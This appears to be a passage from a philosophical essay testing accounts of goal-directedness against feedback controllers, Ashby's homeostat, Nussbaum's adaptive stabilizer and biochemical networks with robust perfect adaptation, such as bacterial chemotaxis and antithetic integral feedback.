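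An invariance test on the organ would show the same thing. If the bowl inside the creature is bent, the marble settles in the new low spot, as it would on a shelf, and the creature leans to one side. If the creature has eyes and can learn, it may notice that the horizon is crooked and stand upright again, with the marble now off-center. It then keeps its target despite the changed mechanism, which the marble can't do because it has no target. The comparison with the solar system can't show whether value or such compensation matters more, since the solar system lacks both and the creature has both.

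To separate them, we need cases that have one without the other. Rainwater that runs down into a hollow where a plant is growing benefits the plant, but nobody would say that the water was trying to reach it. Bedau never claimed that value was sufficient, so this case does not count against his view. The opposite case is harder for his view to handle. Tugby cites a remark by Rosenblueth and Wiener, two of the founders of cybernetics, that a complicated weapon could end up disposed to kill targets its designers never intended, and could do so plastically and persistently. Flint's robot with a flipped sign, which carries the ball to the highest point it can find, is a milder example. Neither behavior benefits anyone, and no one believed or intended that it would. Yet assuming that the weapon had a target would help a person it was following to predict its movements.

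Bedau could say that the weapon merely behaves as if it had a goal. But then, of two weapons with the same parts, making the same corrections when their targets dodge, one could have a goal and the other lack one only because somebody had wanted the first to behave that way. Bedau seems prepared to accept this, having concluded from all the pendulums that a system's internal causal workings do not determine whether its behavior is goal-directed.

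## Thermostats and self-adjusting controllers

A thermostat compares a thermometer reading with a setting on a dial and adjusts a heater to close the gap. No part of Bedau's pendulums does anything similar. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* gives the thermostat as the classic simple example of a system with a goal. According to that entry, a merely stable system returns to equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed one has to intervene to maintain a condition that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. A room temperature of 20 degrees on a freezing day is such a condition, since the room cools as soon as the heater stops. Whether the room stays at its setting when the weather or the insulation changes depends on how the thermostat converts its reading into a signal for the heater.

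A simple model of the room is

C dT/dt = b·v − h(T − T_out)

where T is the temperature of the room and T_out the temperature outside. C is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, and h is the heat that escapes for each degree of difference between inside and outside, so good insulation means a small h. The control signal is v, and b is the heater's strength, so the heater supplies heat at the rate b·v. The set point r is the temperature on the dial. In the examples below, r is 20 degrees, T_out is 0, h is 0.1 kilowatts per degree and b is 1, unless something changes them.

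### Proportional control

In proportional control, the signal is proportional to the gap between the set point and the reading: v = K(r − T). The constant K is called the gain. When the room has stopped warming or cooling, dT/dt is zero, so with b = 1

0 = K(r − T) − h(T − T_out)

and the resting temperature is

T* = (K r + h T_out)/(K + h)

This is a weighted average of the set point and the outdoor temperature. With K = 0.9, the room settles at 18 degrees instead of 20. It can't settle at 20, because the gap would be zero and the heater would be off. At 18 degrees, the gap of 2 produces a signal of 1.8, so the heater supplies 1.8 kilowatts, the same amount that escapes.

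The resting temperature also changes whenever one of the constants changes. If the temperature outside drops to −10, the room settles at 17. If someone opens a window and h triples, it settles at 15. Raising K to 1.9 brings the room up to 19, and raising K to 9.9 brings it to 19.8. The shortfall is h(r − T_out)/(K + h). No finite gain reduces this to zero, and the steam engine's governor has the same fault.

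This room is mathematically the same as the ball in honey. We can rewrite its equation as C dT/dt = −(K + h)(T − T*), which describes a parabolic bowl with its lowest point at T*. Colder weather shifts the bowl's lowest point, and a higher gain makes the bowl steeper. So if the target is 20 degrees, give or take half a degree, the thermostat with K = 9.9 passes in freezing weather only because its bowl is steep. Many household thermostats switch the heater fully on below the set point and off above it, which keeps the temperature cycling within a narrow band, much as a very high gain would.

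### Integral control

Integral control sets how fast the signal changes, instead of the signal itself:

dv/dt = k(r − T)

The signal v rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm, so it is a running total of past errors. It can stay constant only if r − T is zero, so the only possible resting temperature is T = r, whatever the values of b, h and k. The signal needed to keep the room there is v* = h(r − T_out)/b, which depends on b and h.

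It remains to check that the room actually reaches r. Write e for the error T − r. Differentiating the room's equation, with the weather constant, and substituting for dv/dt gives

C e″ + h e′ + b k e = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring, or of a pendulum making small swings. If b, h and k are all positive, every solution decays to zero, perhaps after the room's temperature has swung above and below r a few times. The model leaves out the thermometer's delay, which in a real room can make the swings grow if k is too large.

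The table gives the resting temperatures in degrees, with K = 0.9 for proportional control.

| Change | Proportional control | Integral control | Signal v under integral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| Temperature outside drops to −10 | 17 | 20 | 3 |
| Window opens, so h triples | 15 | 20 | 6 |
| Heater becomes twice as strong | 18.9 | 20 | 1 |
| Thermometer reads 2 degrees too high | 16.2 | 18 | 1.8 |

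The last column lists what adapted. Opening the window is a fair test because the room cools to 6.7 degrees if someone first clamps the signal at 2. When the signal is free to change, it climbs to 6 and compensates for the open window, returning the room to 20 degrees. The ball had no counterpart to v.

But the invariance holds only within the heater's capacity. Suppose the heater can supply at most 2.5 kilowatts. When it is −10 outside, holding 20 degrees takes 3 kilowatts, so the heater runs at full power and the room settles at 15. Any further drop in the outdoor temperature lowers the room's temperature by the same amount, as if there were no thermostat. If the controller keeps adding up the error while the heater is at full power, its signal climbs far above the heater's maximum, and the room overheats when it gets warmer outside. The heater also cannot cool the room, so on a 25-degree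 day the room settles at 25.

Reversing the heater is worse. If the heater is a heat pump wired backwards, b = −1 and a signal for more heat produces cooling. When the room is slightly cold, v rises, the pump cools the room further, and v rises faster. With C = 0.1 kilowatt-hours per degree and k = 0.05, the error eventually doubles about every 1.9 hours, until the pump reaches full power. The set point is still an equilibrium, but an unstable one, like a pendulum balanced upright on a rigid rod. The dial still reads 20 and the control rule is unchanged, but the controller now drives the room away from 20.

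### Where the target sits

A faulty thermometer, by contrast, changes the temperature at which the room settles. If it reads s degrees too high, the controller works with dv/dt = k(r − T − s), and the room settles at r − s, which the controller holds as firmly as it held r. With r = 20 and s = 2, the room stays at 18 degrees whether the window is open or shut. Turning the dial down by 2 degrees would have the same result, whereas a stronger heater has no lasting effect on the temperature.

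This pattern suggests that a system's goal lies at the last place in the causal chain where a change alters the target. Here the chain runs from the air to the thermometer, the comparison with the dial, the running total, the heater and back to the air. An error of c degrees in the comparison moves the resting temperature by c. But if someone adds a constant to the signal after the running total, the total shifts by the opposite amount and the temperature returns to where it was. This would place the goal at the comparison, where an engineer would also look for it.

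The idea works less well if the running total leaks. Suppose v loses 1 percent of its value every hour, so that dv/dt = k(r − T) − 0.01v. With k = 0.05, the room settles at 19.6 degrees, and doubling the heater's strength moves it to 19.8. Strictly, the heater then alters the target too, as do the walls and the weather. The same is true of proportional control. Since it is implausible that the goal has moved into the walls, a better version of the idea would compare the sizes of the effects. With the leak, a one-degree change on the dial moves the room by 0.98 degrees, while a one-degree change outdoors moves it by 0.02, so the target is still located mostly at the dial and the thermometer.

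Another difficulty is that the chain is a loop, so what comes last depends on where someone decides it begins. A lamp placed next to the thermometer acts after the heater in one sense, because it warms air that the heater has already warmed, but it changes the temperature at which the room settles. The idea gives the sensible answer only if the chain begins with the quantity the investigator has named as the target.

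A thermostat's target could be either the thermometer reading or the temperature of the room. Perceptual control theory treats behavior as a means of controlling what an organism perceives. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on the theory, holds that a control system controls what it senses rather than what it does. On that account, the thermostat's target is "the thermometer reads 20". A faulty thermometer doesn't change that target, and neither does a hot cup of tea held against the thermometer while the room freezes. If the target is "the room is at 20 degrees", the thermostat misses it in both cases. *Locality of goals* draws the same contrast more generally. It describes a basic thermostat's goal as a function of its input, whereas human goals tend to be functions of the environment.

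An invariance test can distinguish these descriptions if it includes changes to the sensors. A person who wants the room to be warm may notice that they are shivering even though the thermometer reads 20, and turn up the dial. Their shivering gives them a second source of information about the room. The simple thermostat has only its sensor, so it cannot correct for a false reading.

### The internal model principle

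The success of integral control is an instance of a general theorem, the internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and W. M. Wonham published in 1976. The principle applies to regulators that must keep a system's error at zero even after small changes to the plant (the system being regulated). Such a regulator must use feedback from the regulated quantity, and its feedback path must contain a copy of the rule that generates the outside signals it has to follow or cancel.

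In the room, for example, the heater still has to supply 2 kilowatts when the error is zero, so the controller must produce a steady signal without any error. A proportional controller can't do this because its signal is zero when the error is zero, but an integral controller can because its running total stays at whatever level it has reached. The outdoor temperature in the model also stays at whatever level it has, so the two follow the same rule, dv/dt = 0 and dT_out/dt = 0, and this shared rule is called the "internal model".

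If the weather follows a different rule, the integrator no longer matches it. If the temperature outside falls steadily by half a degree an hour, the signal has to keep rising, which requires a constant error, so the room settles one degree below its set point for as long as the fall continues and the heater can keep up. A controller with two integrators in a row can produce a steadily rising signal at zero error, so it can bring the room back to 20. To cancel a smooth daily cycle exactly, a controller would need a part that oscillates with a period of 24 hours.

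Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, contrasts this with error feedback alone, which can only make the error smaller, and only with a high gain. The two columns of resting temperatures in the table show the difference. The theorem therefore implies that a regulator without a certain internal structure, however high its gain, cannot pass a strict invariance test, which requires it to hold its target exactly across a range of insulation and heater strengths.

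The guarantee covers only some changes to environment and mechanism. *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model* (2020) explains that it holds for small enough changes to the plant while the source of the outside signals keeps its own rule. Engineers treat changes to that rule as a separate problem, called adaptive regulation. In general nonlinear systems, the two kinds of change cannot be separated, because the plant and the outside source jointly determine which signals the regulator has to reproduce. In the linear case, the guarantee covers a colder day but may not cover a day when the outside temperature follows a different rule. It also does not cover a reversed heater, because b cannot get from 1 to −1 in small steps without passing through zero, where the heater has no effect.

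"Model" is also a strong word here. In the heated room, someone who knew b and h could work out the outside temperature from a steady signal, with 3 meaning −10 degrees. But a steady 3 could also mean that it is 0 degrees outside and the insulation has got worse, and nothing in the controller distinguishes the two cases. The forum post *The Internal Model Principle* works through an abstract version of the theorem, in which the controller "models" its environment if their states can be paired off and change in step. The pairing works in both directions, so the environment models the controller just as well. If each is described so coarsely that it has only one state, the match is trivial. Wonham himself says that the principle represents only a "primitive" intelligence and leaves adaptation and learning open.

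### Ashby's homeostat

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby describes the homeostat, a machine he built that could become stable again after one of its connections was reversed. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet on top and sends the other three units a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the center. The currents push the magnets, which in turn changes the currents. For some settings of the connections, all four magnets move to the center and return there after a push, while for others they swing away faster and faster.

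The settings can change automatically. Each of the four units has a stepping switch with 25 positions, so there are 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, so no position was designed to be the right one. A switch stays where it is while its magnet is near the center. If the magnet swings out to about 45 degrees, a relay closes and the switch steps from position to position until the magnet comes back.

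In one demonstration, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and reversed the polarity of the connection while it was running. The magnet ran away past the limit, which made the switch step to a new position. That position happened to be stable, so the magnet returned to the center. After a second reversal, the magnet ran away through three unstable positions before the fourth brought it back. In another demonstration, two units acted on each other. Ashby reversed the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and the switch then reached a position that reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. The switch had again compensated for his change without undoing it.

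Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot that keeps an aircraft level. If someone connects the ailerons, the flaps that roll the aircraft, in reverse, the ordinary automatic pilot responds to a small roll by increasing it, and never corrects the error. A homeostat would also increase the roll, but only until the roll reached its limit, and would then try other settings. Ashby says that such a pilot could safely be joined to the ailerons at random. This is optimistic for a low-flying aircraft, because the homeostat can reject a bad setting only after trying it.

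In the most telling test, which Ashby hadn't thought of when he designed the machine, he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fiber so that they could only move together. The system became unstable, and the switches stepped until it was stable again. When he removed the fiber, the system became unstable once more, because the new setting had depended on the fiber. The homeostat could get past an obstacle that nobody had prepared it for because it only needs some stable setting to exist and to turn up soon enough. If half the positions of one switch are good, the search takes two trials on average, but if twenty such switches must all be in good positions at once, it takes about a million.

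The homeostat is also less exact than the integral controller. Its currents are proportional to the magnets' displacements, so a steady sideways push on a magnet should leave it resting off center. No switch will step to correct this unless the displacement reaches about 45 degrees. Integral control would remove the offset, but it fails under a reversal that the homeostat survives.

Ashby notes that the homeostat differs from an ordinary stable machine only if one does not count the switch positions as part of its state. An observer who tracks only the magnets then sees the rule governing them change until they are stable.

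### Nussbaum's controller

Control theorists later asked whether a smooth controller, with no random switches, could do the same. They studied a system with a single variable y,

dy/dt = a y + b u

where u is the controller's output and a and b are unknown numbers, with b not zero. The aim is to bring y to zero from any starting point. If b is positive, u has to push against y, and if b is negative, it has to push the other way. Stephen Morse conjectured in 1983 that no smooth controller of a certain simple kind could stabilize every such system. In the same year, Roger Nussbaum found one that does. Nikitin and Prätzel-Wolters (1991), in *Multiparameter, polynomial adaptive stabilizers*, give it as an example of a universal stabilizer. Its equations are

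u = (k² + 1) cos(πk/2) exp(k²) y

dk/dt = (k² + 1) y

Here k is an internal quantity of the controller, which changes as the system runs. To see why the controller works, divide dy/dt by dk/dt:

dy/dk = a/(k² + 1) + b cos(πk/2) exp(k²)

Suppose y starts above zero, so that k rises. The first term can change y by at most π times the size of a, however far k goes. The cosine in the second term alternates between positive and negative stretches, and the rapid growth of exp(k²) makes each stretch outweigh all the earlier ones combined. So whichever sign b has, k eventually reaches a stretch that drives y down to zero. As y approaches zero, k stops changing. If y starts below zero, k falls instead, and the same argument applies.

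Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a simpler controller of the same type, u = k² cos(k) y with dk/dt = y². They describe its gain as one that can "probe" in both directions. Take a = 1, so that y would grow without limit if left alone, and start with y = 1 and k = 0. Integrating the equations gives

y² = 1 + 2k + 2b[(k² − 2) sin k + 2k cos k]

With b = 1, y rises to about 2.3 before falling to zero, and k stops near 2.8. With b = −1, y rises to about 7.1, and k stops near 6.1. The factor multiplying y in the controller ends up at about −7 in the first system and +37 in the second, so the same controller ends up with the opposite responses that the two systems require.

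As the rise to 7.1 shows, the controller can push hard in the wrong direction before it finds the right one. Brogliato (1992) describes the behavior of such schemes before they settle as quite violent. Steady disturbances also prevent k from ever settling in this simpler controller. The cold room constantly loses heat, which adds a constant term to the equation for its error. If k settled, the error would have to go to zero, but the heat loss would immediately push it away from zero. Helmke and Prätzel-Wolters (1987) found that even arbitrarily small oscillating disturbances can cause bursts of instability in controllers of this type. The disturbance keeps k growing until the gain changes sign, and the controller then pushes the wrong way for a while. When they replaced dk/dt = y² with dk/dt = y, the bursts did not occur.

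Berger and colleagues describe a remedy in which k grows only while y is outside a chosen band around zero. If the disturbance is bounded, k then settles and y approaches the band. This replaces the exact target with a range of acceptable values, which is reasonable if the investigator has named a range in advance.

Someone who runs a reversal test and watches only the outcome can also credit the controller with an ability that belongs to the system it controls. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2025), in *Some Remarks on Positive/Negative Feedback*, constructed a system whose response changes direction repeatedly as the input grows. A suitable feedback brings the system to zero, and so does the same feedback with its sign reversed. The alternation is in the plant here, whereas Nussbaum built it into the controller.

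### Minimal agents or a weak test

All of these machines count as agents under a simple enough definition. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* considers four conditions for calling a thermostat an agent: it has a boundary, it is the source of its own actions, it has a goal, and it selects its outputs based on its inputs to pursue that goal. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reports that the standard artificial intelligence textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, uses the thermostat as an example of a simple reflex agent, which applies fixed rules to what it currently senses. The integral controller does slightly more, since its signal depends on all its past readings.

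*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* adds a more substantial reason for including them. People used to find purpose mysterious because it seems to let a future state affect the present. A cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen speed, uses only present signals. It compares the measured speed with a signal representing the desired speed and adjusts the fuel until the two match. It doesn't need to detect the hill, headwind or heavy trailer that slowed the car. The chapter places the cruise control in the same category as James's frog and Romeo, but notes that nobody can set a driver's own goals by pressing a button, as the driver sets the cruise control's speed.

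Ashby thought living things work like the homeostat. His example is *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube, as described by the biologist Jennings. When a stream of irritating particles reached it, the animal first bent aside, then briefly reversed the current it uses for feeding, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. It moved to the next response only when the irritation continued, as the homeostat steps its switches. If this behavior is enough to make *Stentor* a minimal agent, it is hard to exclude the homeostat by behavior alone.

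Those who exclude such machines appeal to something other than behavior. *A Matter of Time* notes that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all show stable or recurrent behavior, but argues that the norms governing their persistence have different origins. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes the thermostat as a delegated system rather than a delegated agent, because it compares the temperature with a set point but does not assess what matters. Under one causal definition of agency, a thermostat is an agent only together with its designers. These objections would apply even to a thermostat whose target stayed the same under every possible change, so they are objections to treating any test of invariance, however strict, as sufficient for agency.

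*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) raises an objection that bears more directly on the invariance test. It argues that a thermostat merely reacts, because it has no internal dynamics for evaluating alternatives. That seems right for the integral controller, which has only one rule. The homeostat does go through alternatives, but it doesn't evaluate them beforehand. It tries each one and abandons it only after the magnet has run away. An invariance test based only on the final outcome would not detect this difference, but a test that counted failed attempts, or made a single failure fatal, would detect it.

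Which part counts as the regulator is also partly a matter of interpretation. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) defines regulation as keeping the combined state of agent and environment within a "good set". Apart from a technical detail, this definition treats the two alike, so calling one of them the regulator means taking a stance towards it. In the heated room, there is some reason for the usual choice, because clamping the signal stops the temperature from recovering and changing the dial moves the target. But both facts would still be true if we drew the boundary around the thermostat, heater and room together.

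Nussbaum's controller makes the dilemma sharpest because it meets Kosoy's requirement that an agent cope with a whole class of universes. The class here is the systems of the form dy/dt = ay + bu, and the controller's eventual response depends on the sign of b. Anyone who accepts the criterion as it stands must therefore accept that two lines of algebra describe an agent. A good reply is that the class is too small, since every system in it has one variable and two unknown constants. But then surviving a reversal is not enough, and whether a system counts as an agent depends on how many kinds of change it can handle and how little its designer had to know about them.

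## Chemical networks that hold a fixed level

Two chemical reactions are enough to hold a concentration at an exact level, without a thermometer, a dial or a separate controller. Take two substances, A and B:

A + B → 2B, with rate constant k1

B → A, with rate constant k2

In the first reaction, a molecule of B converts a molecule of A into another B. In the second, B turns back into A by itself. In a well-stirred mixture, each reaction runs at its rate constant times the concentrations of the molecules it uses up. If A and B also stand for the two concentrations, then

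dB/dt = k1·A·B − k2·B = B(k1·A − k2)

Whatever B gains, A loses, so the total T = A + B never changes. The mixture is at rest if B = 0 or if A = k2/k1. Replacing A with T − B shows which of these happens:

dB/dt = k1·B(T − k2/k1 − B)

If T is greater than k2/k1 and the mixture starts with any B, B rises or falls until it equals T − k2/k1. That leaves A at k2/k1, whatever the total. With k1 = 1 and k2 = 5, A settles at 5 whether the total is 8 or 20, while B settles at 3 or 15. If the total is 4, B dies out and A ends at 4. The same equations describe an infection that spreads by contact and leaves no immunity, with A as the healthy people and B as the sick. If crowding raises each person's rate of contact in proportion to the population, a larger population ends up with more sick people but the same number of healthy ones.

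*ReactionKinetics* (2011) contrasts this network with the plain two-way reaction between A and B, in which A settles at a fixed share of the total, so doubling the total doubles A. In the first network, each molecule of B produces A at the rate k2 and removes it at the rate k1·A, so extra B speeds up both processes equally and doesn't change the level at which A settles.

Guy Shinar and Martin Feinberg named this property "absolute concentration robustness" in 2010. *Stochastic analysis of biochemical reaction networks with absolute concentration robustness* (2013) restates their definition, under which a system has the property in a substance if that substance has the same concentration in every resting state where all concentrations are positive. Shinar and Feinberg also proved a theorem that can detect the property from the list of reactions. It uses the network's deficiency, which is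 the number of different combinations on either side of an arrow, minus the number of separate groups that the arrows join them into, minus the number of independent ways the reactions can change the concentrations. Here the four combinations are A + B, 2B, B and A, they form two groups, and the concentrations can change in one independent way, so the deficiency is 1. A network has the property in a substance if its deficiency is 1, a positive resting state exists, and two combinations with no route back to them differ only in that substance. A + B and B are two such combinations, and they differ only in A.

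*Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks* points out that most natural networks have a deficiency much greater than one, so the theorem doesn't cover them. But some bacterial signaling systems hold a level fixed in the same way. *Overlaid positive and negative feedback loops shape dynamical properties* analyzes one in which the sensor protein PhoQ both attaches phosphate to another protein, PhoP, and removes it. Extra PhoQ therefore speeds up both steps and leaves the amount of PhoP with phosphate unchanged. When the analysis included a third protein, MgrB, the structure no longer guaranteed this.

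In an invariance test on the two-reaction network, the target might be A = 5 and the disturbance a dose of extra A. Without any B, the extra A would simply stay. With B present, A returns to 5 and B ends up higher. *A hidden integral structure endows Absolute Concentration Robust systems with resilience* (2019) connects this behavior with integral control, and dividing the equation for B by B shows how:

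d(ln B)/dt = k1(A − k2/k1)

The logarithm of B is a running total of the error in A, like the signal of the integral thermostat.

But k1 and k2 are the network's whole mechanism. If warming doubles k2 and leaves k1 alone, A settles at 10. Multiplying both constants by the same number changes only the speed, but any other change moves the level. *Bifunctional enzyme provides absolute concentration robustness in multisite covalent modification networks* (2023) notes that this dependence on the rate constants is the general rule. The network's target therefore stays the same when the total changes, but not when the mechanism does. The network still does something the ball can't, because A is the same in all its resting states. Like the ball and bowl taken together, it has a line of these states, here one for each total.

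### How a bacterium resets its tumbling

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles of about a tenth of a second that leave it facing in a random direction. It is too small to measure the difference in concentration between two places at once. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that the bacterium instead responds to whether the concentration rises as it swims. When an attractant such as the amino acid aspartate is becoming more concentrated, the bacterium tumbles less often, so its runs up the gradient last longer than its runs down.

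Mixing aspartate evenly into the water almost stops the bacteria from tumbling. Over the next several minutes they return to their earlier rate, although the aspartate is still there. This return, called adaptation, lets the bacteria respond to the next rise in aspartate, and it works across five orders of magnitude of background concentration. Similarly, the tare button on a kitchen scale sets the reading to zero with the bowl still on the scale, so that the scale can weigh what goes in next.

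Receptors on the bacterium's surface switch between an active and an inactive form. Active receptors send a signal that causes tumbling, and attractant makes receptors less likely to be active. Two enzymes offset this effect. CheR attaches methyl groups, small chemical tags that make a receptor more likely to be active, and CheB removes them.

Earlier models produced an exact return only if someone chose their rate constants very precisely. Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, found a way to do without this fine-tuning. In the simplest version of their mechanism, CheR works at a constant rate V_R, and CheB acts only on active receptors. If M is the amount of tagged receptor and y is the total activity, then

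dM/dt = V_R − V_B·y/(K + y)

where V_B is CheB's maximum rate and K is the activity at which it works at half that rate. Setting dM/dt to zero gives

y* = K·V_R/(V_B − V_R)

as long as V_R is smaller than V_B. The concentration of attractant does not appear in this formula. A dose of aspartate lowers y, so CheB removes fewer tags while CheR goes on attaching them, and M rises until y is back at y*. With K = 1, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3, the activity returns to 0.5 after every dose. If the cell makes twice as much CheR, V_R becomes 2 and the resting activity rises to 2, but the activity then returns to 2 just as exactly.

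Barkai and Leibler also simulated thousands of versions of a more detailed model, with randomly altered constants. When they changed every constant by a factor of two, over 80 percent of the versions still came within about 15 percent of a perfect return, but the return time varied widely. This fits an earlier observation that genetically identical bacteria differ in how often they tumble and how fast they adapt, but still adapt.

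Uri Alon and colleagues tested the prediction on living bacteria in 1999. They replaced the gene for CheR with one whose output they could control with a chemical. They also varied the amounts of CheB and other proteins in the network, including CheZ, which shuts off the tumbling signal. They used video microscopy to count tumbles with and without a saturating dose of aspartate. Precision is the tumbling rate of undosed cells divided by the rate at which dosed cells settled, so 1 means an exact return. The adaptation time is how long the dosed cells took to get halfway back.

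| Protein level | Resting tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 |
| CheR at 0.4 times normal | 0.19 | 22 | 1.1 |
| CheR at 5.7 times normal | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |
| CheB at 0.4 times normal | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 |
| CheB at 12 times normal | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 |
| No CheZ | 1.6 | 10 | 1.1 |

The resting rate varied more than tenfold and the adaptation time more than twentyfold, while the precision stayed at 1 to within experimental error. For CheR, this held over a roughly hundredfold range, up to 50 times the normal level. Cells with no CheR neither tumbled nor adapted to aspartate.

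Alon and colleagues also tested which part of the network was responsible for adaptation. Many researchers had credited a feedback loop in which active receptors make CheB work faster. When the team replaced CheB with a shortened form that the receptors cannot speed up, the cells still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. The loop is therefore not essential. Barkai and Leibler's mechanism requires only that CheB act exclusively on active receptors.

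Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* that integral control is built into Barkai and Leibler's model, and argued that perfect adaptation cannot be robust without some form of it. The number of tags is the running total, because it stops changing only when the activity is at y*. The amounts of CheR and CheB set y*, and Barkai and Leibler note that a cell could change it over longer periods by making more or less of these enzymes.

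Whether the bacterium passes the invariance test depends on how the target is described. Nearly every altered strain misses a target of 0.44 tumbles per second, but they all reach a target of "the rate before the dose". The second description is fair because someone with a video camera could check it without knowing anything about the proteins, and because a cell can fail to meet it. Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014), in *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, found that adaptation becomes less exact as the concentration of attractant increases.

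But neither rate is a plausible goal for a bacterium. Strains that adapt exactly but have an unusual resting rate climb gradients about as well as normal ones. Strains that lack both CheR and CheB tumble at nearly the normal rate but adapt only partly, and they climb badly. A bacterium has to depart from its resting rate to climb at all, so that rate is more like the zero on the kitchen scale than a goal. If *E. coli* has a target, reaching food is a better candidate, and a steady tumbling rate in evenly mixed water isn't evidence that it has that target.

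### Two molecules that cancel each other

The bacterial mechanism evolved to regulate one particular set of receptors. Briat, Gupta and Khammash (2014), in *Antithetic Integral Feedback ensures robust perfect adaptation in noisy biomolecular networks*, designed a controller that one can attach to a network without knowing its rate constants. It uses two new molecules, Z1 and Z2, and four reactions:

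1. The cell makes Z1 at a constant rate μ.
2. It makes Z2 at the rate θX, where X is the amount of the molecule to be regulated.
3. Z1 and Z2 destroy each other in pairs, at the rate η·Z1·Z2.
4. Z1 speeds up the production of a molecule that leads, directly or through other steps, to more X.

The two controller molecules therefore obey

dZ1/dt = μ − η·Z1·Z2

dZ2/dt = θX − η·Z1·Z2

Both lose molecules at the same rate, so subtracting the second equation from the first removes that term:

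d(Z1 − Z2)/dt = μ − θX

The difference between Z1 and Z2 is the running total of the error. If the system settles, the left-hand side is zero and X = μ/θ. This level does not depend on η, the strength of the fourth reaction, or any constants from the controlled network.

In one simulation by Briat and colleagues, Z1 speeds up production of a gene's messenger RNA, the working copy from which the cell makes a protein, and X is the amount of that protein. With μ = 3 and θ = 1, the target is 3 molecules. Partway through, they doubled the rate at which each messenger produces protein. The average protein level jumped and then returned to 3. With their constants, this return requires the average amount of Z1 to fall from 3 to 1.5, which offsets the faster protein production. A simpler feedback, in which the protein directly slows production of its own messenger, did not bring the level back.

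The result holds only if X responds to the molecule that Z1 acts on and the whole system settles. The controller can only add to production, so it can't bring X down to a target below what the network makes without it. Because cells contain so few copies of some molecules, the amounts fluctuate, and the result applies to the average over many cells or over a long time in one cell. Briat and colleagues found that these fluctuations can help. For some values of the constants, a model without randomness oscillates forever, whereas the average over cells with random reactions settles at μ/θ.

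In *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation*, Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues (2019) built the controller in living *E. coli*. For Z1 and Z2 they used SigW and RsiW, two proteins from another bacterium that bind to each other and become inactive. SigW switches on the gene for the regulated protein, AraC, together with a green fluorescent protein that shows how much AraC there is. AraC switches on the gene for RsiW. For comparison, the team built a second strain without this last link, and so without feedback.

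To disturb the cells, they switched on an enzyme that breaks down both AraC and the fluorescent protein. In most conditions, the strain without feedback lost more than 40 percent of its fluorescence, which shows that the disturbance was strong enough for a fair test. The strain with feedback lost almost none, even though the enzyme was still present. In another experiment, the controller regulated a protein that the cells needed for growth. Cooling from 37 to 30 degrees Celsius clearly slowed the growth of the strain without feedback, but the strain with feedback kept its growth rate at one setting of the controller.

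In living cells, the circuit is exact only under some conditions. A gene can produce only so much protein, and cells dilute Z1 and Z2 as they grow and divide, so the running total decays. The circuit adapted perfectly to the enzyme only within roughly a threefold range of protein levels. Outside that range, the feedback reduced the error but did not remove it. Judging by their titles, later papers cited in *Noise in Biomolecular Systems* (2022) describe an integral controller that works outside cells and a related circuit for mammalian cells.

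Aoki and colleagues also proved that a controller must contain this pair of mutually canceling molecules to achieve perfect adaptation in every noisy network it can stabilize. Like the internal model principle, their theorem lets us infer part of a system's internal structure from its success in a strict invariance test.

### Does the energy condition exclude them?

Someone reluctant to call these networks goal-directed might appeal to Heylighen's energy condition, which excludes the ball. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* (Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen, 2021) applies this idea to reaction networks. It compares a leaf, which goes wherever the wind blows, with a sailing boat, which can zigzag against the wind.

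The antithetic controller meets the energy condition. A cell with this controller keeps making Z1 and Z2, which then destroy each other, and Briat and colleagues calculate that the energy the controller uses is proportional to μ. A cell could hold the same target with less energy if μ and θ were both lower. The bacterium's receptors also need a steady supply of chemical energy.

The network of A and B seems at first to need no energy, but this is because its equations leave something out. In a sealed container at a constant temperature, every reaction can also run backwards. Let r1 and r2 be the rate constants of the reverse reactions. At equilibrium, each reaction has to balance its own reverse, a condition known as detailed balance:

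k1·A·B = r1·B² and k2·B = r2·A

The first equation gives B/A = k1/r1, and the second gives B/A = r2/k2. Both can hold only if k1/r1 = r2/k2, and the ratio of B to A is then fixed. Doubling the total therefore doubles A, so the network is no longer robust. The original network holds A at 5 only because both of its reactions run one way. With a total of 8, for example, 15 units of A turn into B in each unit of time, and 15 units of B turn back into A by the other reaction. Something has to drive that circulation, such as an energy-rich molecule that one of the reactions consumes and the surroundings replace.

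Franco and Velázquez (2026), in *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems*, prove a more general result about networks that adapt, meaning that they respond to a signal and then return to their earlier level. If a network obeys detailed balance and exchanges nothing with its surroundings except the signal, its adaptation cannot be robust unless the signal and the regulated product share no ingredients. If other substances can also flow in and out, robust adaptation is possible. Franco and Velázquez consider robustness only to changes in the rate constants that preserve detailed balance.

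Heylighen's condition thus rules out the ball but admits all three networks. It is also less independent of the invariance argument than it seemed, because a chemical network that exactly cancels a lasting disturbance usually needs a supply of energy or materials. The condition therefore can't be used to rule out chemistry that passes the invariance test.

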